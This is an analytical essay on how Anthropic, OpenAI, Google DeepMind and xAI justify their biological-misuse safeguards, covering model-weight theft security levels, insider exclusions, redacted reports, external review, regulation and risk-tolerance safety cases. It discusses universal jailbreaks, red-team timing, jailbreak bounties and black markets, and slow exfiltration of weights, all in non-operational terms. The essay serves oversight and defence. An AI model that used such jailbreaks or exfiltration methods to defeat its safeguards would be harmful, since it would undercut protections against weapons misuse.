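A stolen copy also works on every question, keeps the model's full ability and lasts as long as the thief wants, because the developer cannot patch it. The developer may never find out about the theft, because a skilled intruder can copy the weights without altering the original file, as SecurityWeek pointed out. Any argument that a hosted model's safeguards are sufficient therefore also depends on the developer's security.

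A novice who wants a biological weapon is unlikely to break into an AI company, and would need expensive hardware to run a stolen model. More realistically, criminals or a rival might steal the weights for other reasons, and the copy might then spread because someone sells, leaks or deliberately publishes it.

### Five levels of security

Outsiders usually compare the developers' security using the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. Each level describes the attackers that a system can probably stop.

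| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | The same hackers when the theft is a top priority |

The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) says only that a system at SL5, the top security level, "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions.

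### What each developer claimed in 2025

In August 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman assessed the four developers' claims on AI Lab Watch.

| Developer | Claim | Attacker named | Stein-Perlman's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" | Organised crime, terrorists, corporate spies and others, with exceptions | Adequate if true, but one exception is dubious |
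| OpenAI | Risk "sufficiently minimized" | None | Probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | SL2, as its own framework recommends | None beyond those SL2 implies | Believable, but inadequate |
| xAI | Security sufficient to prevent theft | "A motivated non-state actor" | Very implausible |

Stein-Perlman considers SL3 appropriate for models of that generation, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. He thinks real assurance would require SL5, but that even a safety-minded company should not take on that burden alone while it is racing less careful competitors. He also thinks a leak of the 2025 models to extremists would have raised biological risk only somewhat, and that most of the danger comes from later models.

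Google DeepMind's claim was the most believable by this measure, but also the least reassuring. The company had said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might be dangerous, yet it claimed protection only against fairly opportunistic thieves. This shortfall matters less if the company was right to conclude later that the model was below its critical level. OpenAI's claim is the hardest to test, because readers cannot tell what would count against it without knowing which attackers OpenAI had in mind.

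xAI made the boldest claim. Taken literally, "a motivated non-state actor" includes xAI's own employees and the best criminal hackers in the world, both of which Anthropic at least partly excludes. Stein-Perlman notes that xAI gave no justification and that even Google does not claim to be that secure. On the day xAI made the claim, news broke that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. That leak did not involve weights, so it does not disprove the claim, but it is a reason to want evidence for it.

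### The evidence behind Anthropic's claim

Anthropic published much more about its security than the others did. For ASL-3 it added more than 100 controls, most of them standard practice at security-conscious companies. Two directly target weight theft.

The first limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a low limit gives the company time to notice a theft. If a model is 2 terabytes (an invented but realistic figure), an intruder who can send out 100 megabits per second needs about 44 hours to copy it. At 1 megabit per second, the same theft takes about 185 days. Anthropic did not say what its limits were. In May 2025 it called them preliminary and expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult.

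Under the second control, employees who want access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's approval. Their access expires automatically. Together, these requirements should prevent an attacker who takes over one account from using it to reach the weights.

The outside checks are less informative. Auditors examined Anthropic's early plans for ASL-3 security and suggested important improvements. The company also holds certifications such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, which show that it has ordinary security procedures and follows them, but not that a criminal group would fail to steal a model. Anthropic also hires experts to simulate attacks, which come closer to testing that, but its report doesn't include the results. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that its controls have exceptions and bypasses, which it was working to reduce.

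Anthropic also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just within the 5–10% its policy had anticipated. That share reflects Anthropic's effort on security but doesn't show how well the weights are protected.

### The change to the insider rule

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the release had to meet. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy amended a footnote about which insiders the standard excluded. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and any insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the amendment a "minor revision" in the log.

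A "sophisticated" insider here is anyone, whatever their skill, who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic still promised robust controls against other employees, but the insiders it excluded are the best placed to steal a model.

In the policy's changelog, Anthropic argued that the relevant biological threat involves large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It added that the relatively few employees who might be able to steal a model do not significantly affect the risk. It also said that the dangers associated with the other ASL-3 capability threshold, on automating AI research, generally do not depend on theft.

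The day after the release, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security standard just in time to meet it. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, Greenblatt (2025) pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered. If "systems that process model weights" includes most ways of working with a model, the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff. He also suspected that Anthropic had not been complying with the old wording, since otherwise it had little reason to change it.

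That suspicion was reasonable, given what the policy required if Anthropic could not meet the security standard for a model that needed it. The company had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance or, failing that, delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable. But the timing does not prove a breach, and Greenblatt allowed that temporary measures might have kept the company compliant. He also praised Anthropic for publishing its policy changes and considered the other companies' security commitments worse.

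Anthropic's reasons are only partly convincing. Jailbreaks may well be the more likely route to widespread misuse, but that does not make theft negligible, particularly since Anthropic can fix a jailbreak but cannot recall a stolen copy. Anthropic also argued that few employees could steal a model, but it should have said how many. Greenblatt had some sympathy with the view that security matters less when the risk is a model helping novices with known weapons. He worried more that the same security standard would later have to protect far more capable models. That concern is more pressing now that ASL-3 covers Claude Opus 5.

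Greenblatt and Stein-Perlman argue that the exclusion undermines the rest of the claim. Criminal groups often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access, so a company that cannot stop its own insiders may not be able to stop the outsiders it promises to stop. This objection is strong, but Anthropic's controls partly address it. A hacker with only a stolen password lacks the approved laptop and security key that a dishonest employee already has, and requiring a second person's approval hinders both. How much protection remains depends on how many people have standing access that needs no approval, a number Anthropic has not disclosed.

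Anthropic decides for itself when to change these rules. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, by the news site Obsolete, reports a spokesperson's reply to questions about a different weakening of the policy. The spokesperson rejected the idea that the company can update the policy at any time, saying that the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable. That process did not prevent a change to the rules eight days before the standard applied.

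### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies' data centres hold copies of the weights. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025) that this probably put Anthropic in breach of its own security standard. He reasoned that the standard promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and that such a team at a cloud company could physically reach the machines if a senior executive approved.

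Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. He later said briefly that the May amendment dealt with Habryka's concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope and doubted that executives would approve such a theft. Treating the scenario as out of scope implies that "insider" can include people who do not work for Anthropic. Habryka said that nobody he had consulted outside the company read the term that way.

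The risk of theft grows with the number of people the definition covers. Habryka had understood the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated that Anthropic's reading would raise that to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the cloud companies had authorised access. If each person had a hypothetical 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 1% with 100 people and about 22% with 2,500.

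Karnofsky later said that he had taken the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he did not know why the policy referred to access to "systems". If an insider who helps interpret the policy could not explain its wording, outsiders have little chance of checking whether Anthropic complies.

The dispute matters less for biological weapons than for whether Anthropic's claim is clear. A cloud company that stole Claude would probably want to improve its own models, not arm terrorists. Habryka put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%, and he did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless. Karnofsky said that his main concern at this level of capability was individuals and small groups of terrorists, and that containing them required enough security to screen off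 "most opportunistic attackers". Anthropic's policy describes ASL-2, the level below the one the company claims to meet, in almost exactly those terms.

### A different reason in 2026

In 2025, Anthropic said that the threats behind its security standard did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. In its February 2026 risk report, it still excluded these insiders and the most capable state hackers, but now because defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons can be true, but the newer one is more candid, and it makes it more plausible that Anthropic could not meet the earlier standard, as critics suspected.

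Anthropic's definition of an insider is no clearer in this report. One passage excludes insiders with persistent access to the relevant systems, while a footnote also excludes those who can request temporary access. Neither mentions the staff of cloud companies.

The report lists ten notable controls, with some details redacted for public safety. Several make stolen passwords less useful. For example, only approved devices can log in to systems that hold weights, and those systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks. Anthropic says its limits on outgoing data make a large theft slower and easier to detect. This is a more modest claim than the 2025 hope of making undetected theft very difficult. Anthropic again gives no rate, and no results from simulated attacks.

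GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the new policy, Anthropic has committed to keep at least ASL-3 protections, including security, for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to drop below ASL-3 because a rival had weaker security. But ASL-3 does not cover the state hackers that its planned successor, ASL-4, was meant to stop.

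Excluding states is easier to defend if no one else could carry out such a theft and states would gain little from the model. The 2025 policy relied on the second condition, saying that further tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. That does not cover the possibility that a state's copy later leaks. Stein-Perlman accused the companies of avoiding this possibility, which is slightly unfair to Anthropic, whose safeguards report considered the spread of a stolen copy. But Anthropic relied there on noticing the copy and shutting it down, and it is hard to see how a company could do that on a foreign government's computers.

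The first condition may not last either. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable. Controls that could keep out most criminal groups in 2025 might therefore fail to do so later, so such a claim needs regular retesting.

An outside review could provide that, but the yearly review in Anthropic's 2025 policy checked only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether its protections worked. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. Such a review could examine the security claim itself if the reviewers can see the redacted details and the results of the simulated attacks.

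## Confidential full reports and public summaries

Anthropic and OpenAI each write a full internal report arguing that their biological safeguards are sufficient, and publish a shorter version. They rely on the full report when deciding whether to release a model. Some of the omitted material would be dangerous to publish, but other omissions mainly stop readers from checking whether the conclusion follows.

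### What the 2025 documents left out

In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic explained that the internal version has more detail on three kinds of sensitive content: proprietary company information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses it was still refining. The public version's clearest gaps are in an appendix that lists the policy's seven criteria beside Anthropic's evidence for each.

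Anthropic offers the public no evidence for two of the criteria. One requires a "compelling case" that Anthropic has sufficiently mapped the threats and the ways an attacker could misuse the model. Anthropic's entire answer is that the details of its threat models are "internal only". The other requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the criteria when they run on a partner's systems. Anthropic did this internally and kept the result private for confidentiality.

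The main text outlines the threat models, but Anthropic warns that the outline does not fully explain or defend them. This is the most serious gap in the document, because readers cannot tell whether Anthropic guarded against the right paths to misuse. The policy also doesn't say whom the case has to convince, so Anthropic's own judgement could be enough to meet the criterion.

In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI calls its section on biological safeguards a public summary of an internal safeguards report. The internal report includes details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication, such as information an attacker could use. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group drew on the internal report when it found the safeguards sufficient.

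OpenAI does not mark its omissions, so a reader cannot tell, for example, whether it removed the average time to patch a jailbreak or never measured it. It also did not publish the "internal thresholds" for biological risk that it used to sort its red-teamers' submissions.

The card does show that a company can describe dangerous knowledge without passing it on. OpenAI published the three main categories it uses to train the model and its monitor:

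- Help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA.
- Detailed help with making, altering or using a biological agent that can reproduce itself, which may also serve vaccine research.
- General explanations that would not directly enable anyone to carry out an experiment.

A biologist can criticise these boundaries without seeing OpenAI's secret list of critical steps.

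### The redactions of February 2026

Anthropic marked the redactions in the text of its February 2026 risk report. The chapter on known weapons and the appendices together contain at least a dozen.

| What Anthropic removed | Reason given | What a reader can still tell |
|---|---|---|
| A whole section in the list of protections for ASL-3 models | Public safety | Anthropic probably has a protection it does not want to name |
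| One of five changes to its protections since May 2025 | None | Only that there was another change |
| One of eight routes to sustained help | None | Only that the route exists |
| A whole appendix | Public safety | Nothing about its subject |
| Details of exemptions, the bug bounty and the search for jailbreaks on criminal markets | Public safety | How each measure works in outline |
| Details of how much jailbreaks degrade the model's answers | Public safety | Most jailbreaks seem to degrade them, sometimes substantially |
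| Details about stolen copies of a model and about the approval of access to weights | Public safety | Anthropic's general reasoning |

Marking the cuts is a clear improvement on 2025, because readers can see where parts of the argument are missing. The reasons for the cuts are less helpful, because when Anthropic gives one, it is always "public safety", whether the missing text concerns a criminal market or the company's own approval process.

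Some of the redactions are well chosen. Anthropic disclosed that since November 2025 it has granted exemptions from its classifiers to individual employees of large organisations instead of to everyone there, and that it now considers whether an organisation's work could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. It redacted further details of those criteria, which an impostor could use to prepare an application, but readers still learn what kind of check Anthropic does.

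Redacting the route is harder to justify than redacting a protection, because it makes the safeguards look stronger than they are, while a hidden protection presumably does the opposite. Readers also cannot tell how much risk the hidden route adds. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the seven published routes has a 0.1% chance of leading to an attack in a given year, or about 0.7% in total. A hidden route with a 0.1% chance would add little, but one with a 2% chance would account for about three-quarters of the total risk. Anthropic gives at least a rough view of how likely each published route is, and it could have done the same for the redacted one without describing it.

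In 2026, Anthropic also described its checks on the classifiers in Amazon's and Google's clouds, after keeping its account of partner-hosted models private in 2025. The description does not mention Microsoft's Azure, through which Anthropic also offers Claude Opus 4.6. There may be a simple explanation, for example if requests from Azure pass through a platform that Anthropic already tests, but in 2025 nobody outside the company had enough information to ask whether Azure was covered.

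### How much each secret protects

The companies' strongest reason for secrecy is that a full threat model would be a guide for attackers, since it shows where people trying to make a weapon usually fail and how an AI model could help them.

This reason applies to only part of what the companies withhold, because the withheld items differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

| Item | Would it help an attacker? | What the company could safely publish |
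|---|---|---|
| The steps to a weapon, and where a model helps most | Yes, a lot | The type of weapon and attacker, and whether outside experts agree with the analysis |
| Working jailbreaks and unfixed weaknesses | Yes, until the company fixes them | How many testers found, and how long each took to find and fix |
| Criteria for exempting trusted users | Somewhat | The number of exemptions and the kinds of organisation that have them |
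| The design of the filters | Somewhat | Results of tests on them |
| The attacker's assumed skill, time and budget | Very little | The assumptions |
| The amount of risk the company accepts | No | The limit, in words or numbers |
| An outside reviewer's verdict | No, if it leaves out unfixed weaknesses | The verdict and the general reasons for it |

Attackers already know how much time and money they have, so a company reveals little by publishing its assumptions about them. The strongest objection is that attackers would learn what level of effort the company has not prepared for, but Anthropic already accepts that risk when it discusses theft. Its February report lists the attackers its security does not aim to stop, including state programmes that specifically target the company and about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing. Anthropic could probably publish similar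 limits for biological misuse.

Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for withholding text than public safety, because it serves the company. In its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, Anthropic said it removed commercially sensitive text when the public benefit did not justify revealing it. This sensible test would allow the company to hide how a classifier is engineered but would make it hard to justify hiding how often the classifier fails. However, Anthropic applies the test itself, and only someone who has read the removed text can tell whether it did so fairly.

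Unfinished analysis is the least convincing of the three reasons. Early estimates can mislead readers, and staff may write less candidly if they expect publication. But if an analysis was good enough to support releasing a model, the company can publish the conclusion and label it provisional. This reason should also be temporary. By 2026, Anthropic could have replaced whatever was preliminary in May 2025 with a finished version, or explained why it had dropped the analysis.

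A company might reply that details that are harmless on their own can become dangerous in combination. That possibility is a good reason to have a qualified outsider read the full text and report whether the cuts were necessary.

### Who has read the full versions

The best-known outside readers of a full argument about biological misuse are UK AISI and CAISI, which both had access to Anthropic's internal safeguards reports. UK AISI also saw some of OpenAI's confidential material, but the ChatGPT agent card does not say that either institute read OpenAI's full safeguards report. In their September 2025 notices, neither institute said whether it found a full argument convincing.

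OpenAI also showed its threat model to specialists, including people from SecureBio, and calls it "externally validated". OpenAI doesn't report what the specialists concluded or whether any of them disagreed, so the public can't check that claim.

Outside biology, Anthropic has allowed much more open reviews. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do, read Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report and other material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's argument and its redactions. METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

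METR's second review was more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that its models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which also drew on non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

METR (2026) said it published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix describing its process and what had changed between them. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines covered in the updated review. METR said it would publish another review if the revision contained anything else that materially affected its opinion.

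METR concluded only that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be very low, not that the risk was high. These reviews show that an outsider can see confidential material, disagree with the company and publish the disagreement without revealing the material. A biological review would need different experts and more careful handling of the text, but its verdict could take the same form.

| Reader | What they could see | What they published |
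|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI | Anthropic's internal safeguards reports, including the biological argument | No verdict on the argument in their September 2025 notices |
| UK AISI | OpenAI's policy text and its monitors' reasoning | No verdict on the argument in its September 2025 notice |
| OpenAI's outside specialists | At least part of the biological threat model | No verdict that OpenAI reports |
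| METR | Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report | A full review, including the redactions |
| METR | Non-public material on automated research | Two versions of a review, with an unfavourable verdict |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced sections on redactions and on outside review, including how the company selects reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews contain. But Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

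The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request a review, but thezvi wrote that it had not requested one for the August risk report and thought it should at least do so next time. That report was a strong candidate for review because Anthropic disclosed the long gap in its biological classifiers there.

So far, the public reviews of Anthropic's biological claims have come from people working without the confidential text. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, one of these reviews, urged Anthropic to have third parties help with new tests and to conduct independent risk assessments. GovAI welcomed the added transparency of the new risk reports but pointed out that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

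### What the law requires

Governments have started to require some of this disclosure, but none of the main laws clearly requires anyone outside an AI company to decide whether its biological safeguards are sufficient.

| Law | Date | What the developer must provide | Must an outsider judge sufficiency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model | No |
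| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Public information about safety protocols | No |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Enforcement since August 2026 | A detailed model report to the regulator | No, but the regulator may evaluate the model |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Access for an annual third-party audit | Not clearly |

#### California and New York

SB 53 applies most strictly to large developers of frontier models. Their central duty, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), is to write, follow and publish a framework covering, among other things, how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far third parties took part, though they can comply by reporting that none did.

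Under the law, a company may redact text to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

By that standard, a "[redacted]" with no stated reason would be hard to defend. But the February risk report may not have to meet that standard. Anthropic says the report may serve some regulatory purposes but does not try to cover them all, and that separate compliance documents address SB 53's specific definitions.

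SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could face a penalty if it publicly called its safeguards sufficient while hiding results that showed they had failed, but probably not if it was honestly too optimistic.

Employees may be a more practical check, because many of them can read material withheld from the public. Anthropic gave its internal stress-testing team and its wider technical staff access to the redacted parts of the sabotage report. California protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report certain dangers to the authorities.

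New York's RAISE Act builds on California's approach. It also permits redactions, and it adds a state office to oversee large developers. The office gives the state more capacity to question developers, but the company still makes the release decision.

#### The European Union

The EU gives a regulator the most direct access to a company's full argument. Under the Code of Practice, developers of the most capable general-purpose models send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. The report must explain why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable and include any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office receives it without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The company publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out sensitive details.

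Developers can sign the Code or show that they comply with the AI Act in another way. The Code asks for independent external evaluations of the model, with exceptions, such as when a company looks for a qualified evaluator but cannot find one. The company sets its own risk levels for deciding what is acceptable, but they must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

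The Code also requires someone to be responsible for "risk assurance", which means checking that the company's risk management is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that this part of the Code covers who at the developer is responsible. An internal auditor, rather than an outside one, could therefore do the checking.

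The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and soon used them to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) date the requests to 24 August. Some accounts give 29 August, the day a senior commissioner confirmed the requests, according to *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

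One set of the European Commission's requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the recipients. Companies can be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if their answers are inadequate.

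Such an evaluation could produce the independent judgement that is missing elsewhere, but the AI Office does not have to carry one out. It must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so it might reach a firm view of a company's safeguards but publish little of it. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has set up a whistleblower tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, which should help it detect when a company's account is wrong.

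#### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which provides for annual third-party audits from 2028, comes closest to requiring a regular outside check. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own framework, or whether the framework is strict enough. Huxiu describes the audits as an indirect way to control how companies develop models, which is closer to the first kind of check.

An auditor who checked where Anthropic's biological classifiers were running might have discovered that they did not cover the contractors' platforms. A reviewer who read only the full February risk report could have missed the gap, since even an unredacted report contains only what the company knows and chooses to write down. But an auditor would struggle to find that a company had broken its framework if the framework requires only that risk be "low" and never defines the word.

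## Missing risk tolerances and attacker assumptions

Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to keep risk "low" unless the company has said what "low" means. The company needs to state a risk tolerance and a method for turning its test results into a risk estimate that could exceed that tolerance. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for a hypothetical developer. The team included UK AISI staff and published the paper in May, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

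### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

The developer in the example has a model that would be dangerous without safeguards. It wants to show that, with them, the harm it expects the model to add stays below a threshold, T, which might be a number of deaths per year. The attacker it has in mind is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The argument then goes as follows:

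1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what the attacker would need to ask.
2. A red team tries to get answers. The developer marks each answer between 0 (no help) and 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's answer), and plots how many requests each tester has fulfilled against the time spent.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Real bans would interrupt the search, so it only tells testers when it would have banned them. A second team measures how long a banned user needs to get back in.
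4. Experts estimate how many people attempt an attack each year, how long they persist, and how their chance of success grows with time, both without the model and with an unprotected version of it.
5. An "uplift model" combines all this into the yearly harm that the protected model adds.
6. The developer releases the model only if that figure is below T. It keeps testing after release, and acts within a month if the figure is heading above T.

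The uplift model calculates yearly risk as:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds, and f(t) is the distribution of attempt lengths. The harm the model adds is R with the protected model minus R with no model.

Safeguards enter the calculation by slowing the attacker down. If an attacker can usefully make Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days on an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes an extra E(r) days, then:

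p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

An attacker who keeps trying reaches the same chance of success, but later. In an invented example, an attacker needs 60 requests and makes three a day, which takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the whole attempt takes 60. The safeguards then reduce risk only if some of the people who would have persisted for 20 days give up before day 60.

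The red-teaming results that developers publish cannot show on their own that safeguards are sufficient. In Anthropic's public challenge, the four people who found a universal jailbreak needed about 50 hours on average, or roughly six eight-hour days. Once they had it, further questions took little effort. Six extra days would probably not deter someone who already plans to spend two months on a weapon. The real delay may be much longer, because a novice would need more time than those testers did, and bans and repairs to the safeguards would slow an attacker further. But whether any delay is a "significant obstacle" depends on how long attackers are willing to persist, which red-teaming cannot measure.

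Clymer and colleagues also justify the month allowed for reacting in a way that others can check. They simulated the release of a universal jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards at once. With their example settings, the yearly risk took three months to rise above T because attackers need time to use the jailbreak, so a developer that reacts within one month would be in time. They concede that a month is too slow if a jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem. Anthropic left a similar gap when it set aside short planning sessions.

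Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and admit some of its assumptions are false. For example, the toy model assumes that AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes, and that attackers ask the same questions in the same order whether or not the AI has safeguards. Its main advantage is that its assumptions are visible, so a critic who thinks $30,000 is too low can change the figure and see whether the conclusion still holds.

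### What a tolerance does

A simpler calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why the threshold matters. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 0.5% chance with an unprotected model.

- Without AI: 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 successes a year
- With an unprotected model: 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 successes a year
- Added by the model: 0.4 successes a year

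If safeguards stop 90% of the 0.4 added successes a year, 0.04 a year remain, or one every 25 years. A company with a tolerance of 0.01 a year, or one every 100 years, could not release this model unless its safeguards stopped at least 97.5% of the added successes (1 − 0.01/0.4).

Without a stated risk tolerance, no test result can count as a failure. The company could call 90% sufficient, but it could have said the same about 80% or 50%, since each is an obstacle of some kind.

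A risk tolerance alone can't determine whether safeguards are sufficient, because that also depends on the attackers. With 10 attempts a year instead of 100, the same safeguards would leave 0.004 added successes, well below the target. With 1,000 attempts, they would leave 0.4, which is 40 times the target. A company also can't take the 90% figure from a test in which its filters blocked 90% of harmful prompts, because that average can hide one jailbreak that always works.

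### How such arguments fail

Even an argument with all its parts can be wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, drew up a checklist of ways this happens. They wrote it for claims that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, but most of it also applies to biological safeguards. The checklist has four groups:

- Faulty reasoning, such as using a word like "uplift" in a strict sense in the conclusion and a looser one in the supporting steps. OpenAI's 2025 argument had a related fault, because it claimed that users "cannot cause severe harm" but gave reasons to think only that it would be difficult.
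- Uncertainty about the future, including attackers whose abilities or profiles the developer did not consider. In biology, one example is a trained scientist who needs a few good answers instead of months of help.
- Incompleteness, such as overlooking how the model interacts with the systems around it. Anthropic's classifiers may have worked well for the eleven months in which they were not running on its contractors' platforms.
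- Cognitive biases, such as looking mainly for evidence that supports the case.

Barrett and colleagues take the last group seriously because the people who write a safety case usually want to show that the system is safe. They recommend that the developer appoint internal challengers to find flaws, and then bring in outsiders to do the same.

They also tried to calculate how confident a decision-maker should be in an argument as a whole. For a small fragment with seven components, all of which had to be true, 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component. The example safety case has 11 claims at its lowest level. If a reviewer were 95% confident in each and the claims were independent, the reviewer could be only about 57% confident that all of them are true (0.95^11). This figure is probably too pessimistic, because the developer in the example tries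 to be cautious throughout, and one false claim would not necessarily push the risk above T. Still, a risk estimate just below the tolerance provides little reassurance.

A more basic objection from safety engineers is that AI researchers mostly make their safety arguments about a finished model, at release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan raise it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), which compares the AI field's safety cases with those that industries such as nuclear power have used for decades. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not just because its test flights succeeded. An argument that a developer writes only after building the system can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company already intended to do.

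This criticism of the example safety case is partly fair. The hypothetical developer does keep testing after release, but the case starts with a model that is already dangerous. It mentions removing dangerous biology from the training data only in an appendix, as another option. A case that covered the model's whole life would have to explain why the developer gave it dangerous abilities at all.

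Feakins and colleagues describe a practice quite unlike that of the AI companies, in which regulators, users and developers all have to decide how much risk they will tolerate. A named "risk owner" then accepts the remaining risk or spends more on reducing it. British safety regulation relies on the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means that the owner may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

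Anthropic's argument that extreme precautions would bring too little benefit for their burden resembles this principle. But a company that relies on it should show how burdensome the next safeguard would be and how much risk it would remove. Competitors' safeguards are also evidence of what is practicable. FAR.AI found universal chemical jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for the leading Claude and GPT models, so xAI and Google DeepMind would find it hard to argue that stronger chemical safeguards are impractical.

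### What the 2025 claims leave out

The table sets the public arguments of 2025 beside the example. A dash means that the developer gave no assumption.

| Argument | Skill | Time | Money | Accounts | Queries | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example safety case | Little or no experience | More than two weeks | Under $30,000 | Cost of replacing a banned account, measured separately | A fixed number per day | Expected yearly harm below T |
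| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Basic science or engineering background | Weeks or months | – | – | Dozens | "Significant obstacles" |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | Novices, and experts with known threats | Weeks or months | – | – | Persistent probing, no number | "Sufficiently minimize" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | – | A long period | Few resources, no figure | – | Many, no number | Mitigations "address the risks" |
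| xAI, Grok 4 | – | – | – | – | – | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered |

Anthropic comes closest to describing an attacker and is the only one of the four to give even a rough number of queries. None gives a figure for money or accounts, although both could change the verdict. In the example safety case, the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay, so it has to decide how much that is. In May 2025, Anthropic's top bounty was under $30,000, so a novice with the largest budget in the example could have outbid it, if they could find a willing seller. The same novice could not have matched the later maximum of $45,000. Without a stated budget, readers cannot tell whether Anthropic chose either amount with such a buyer in mind.

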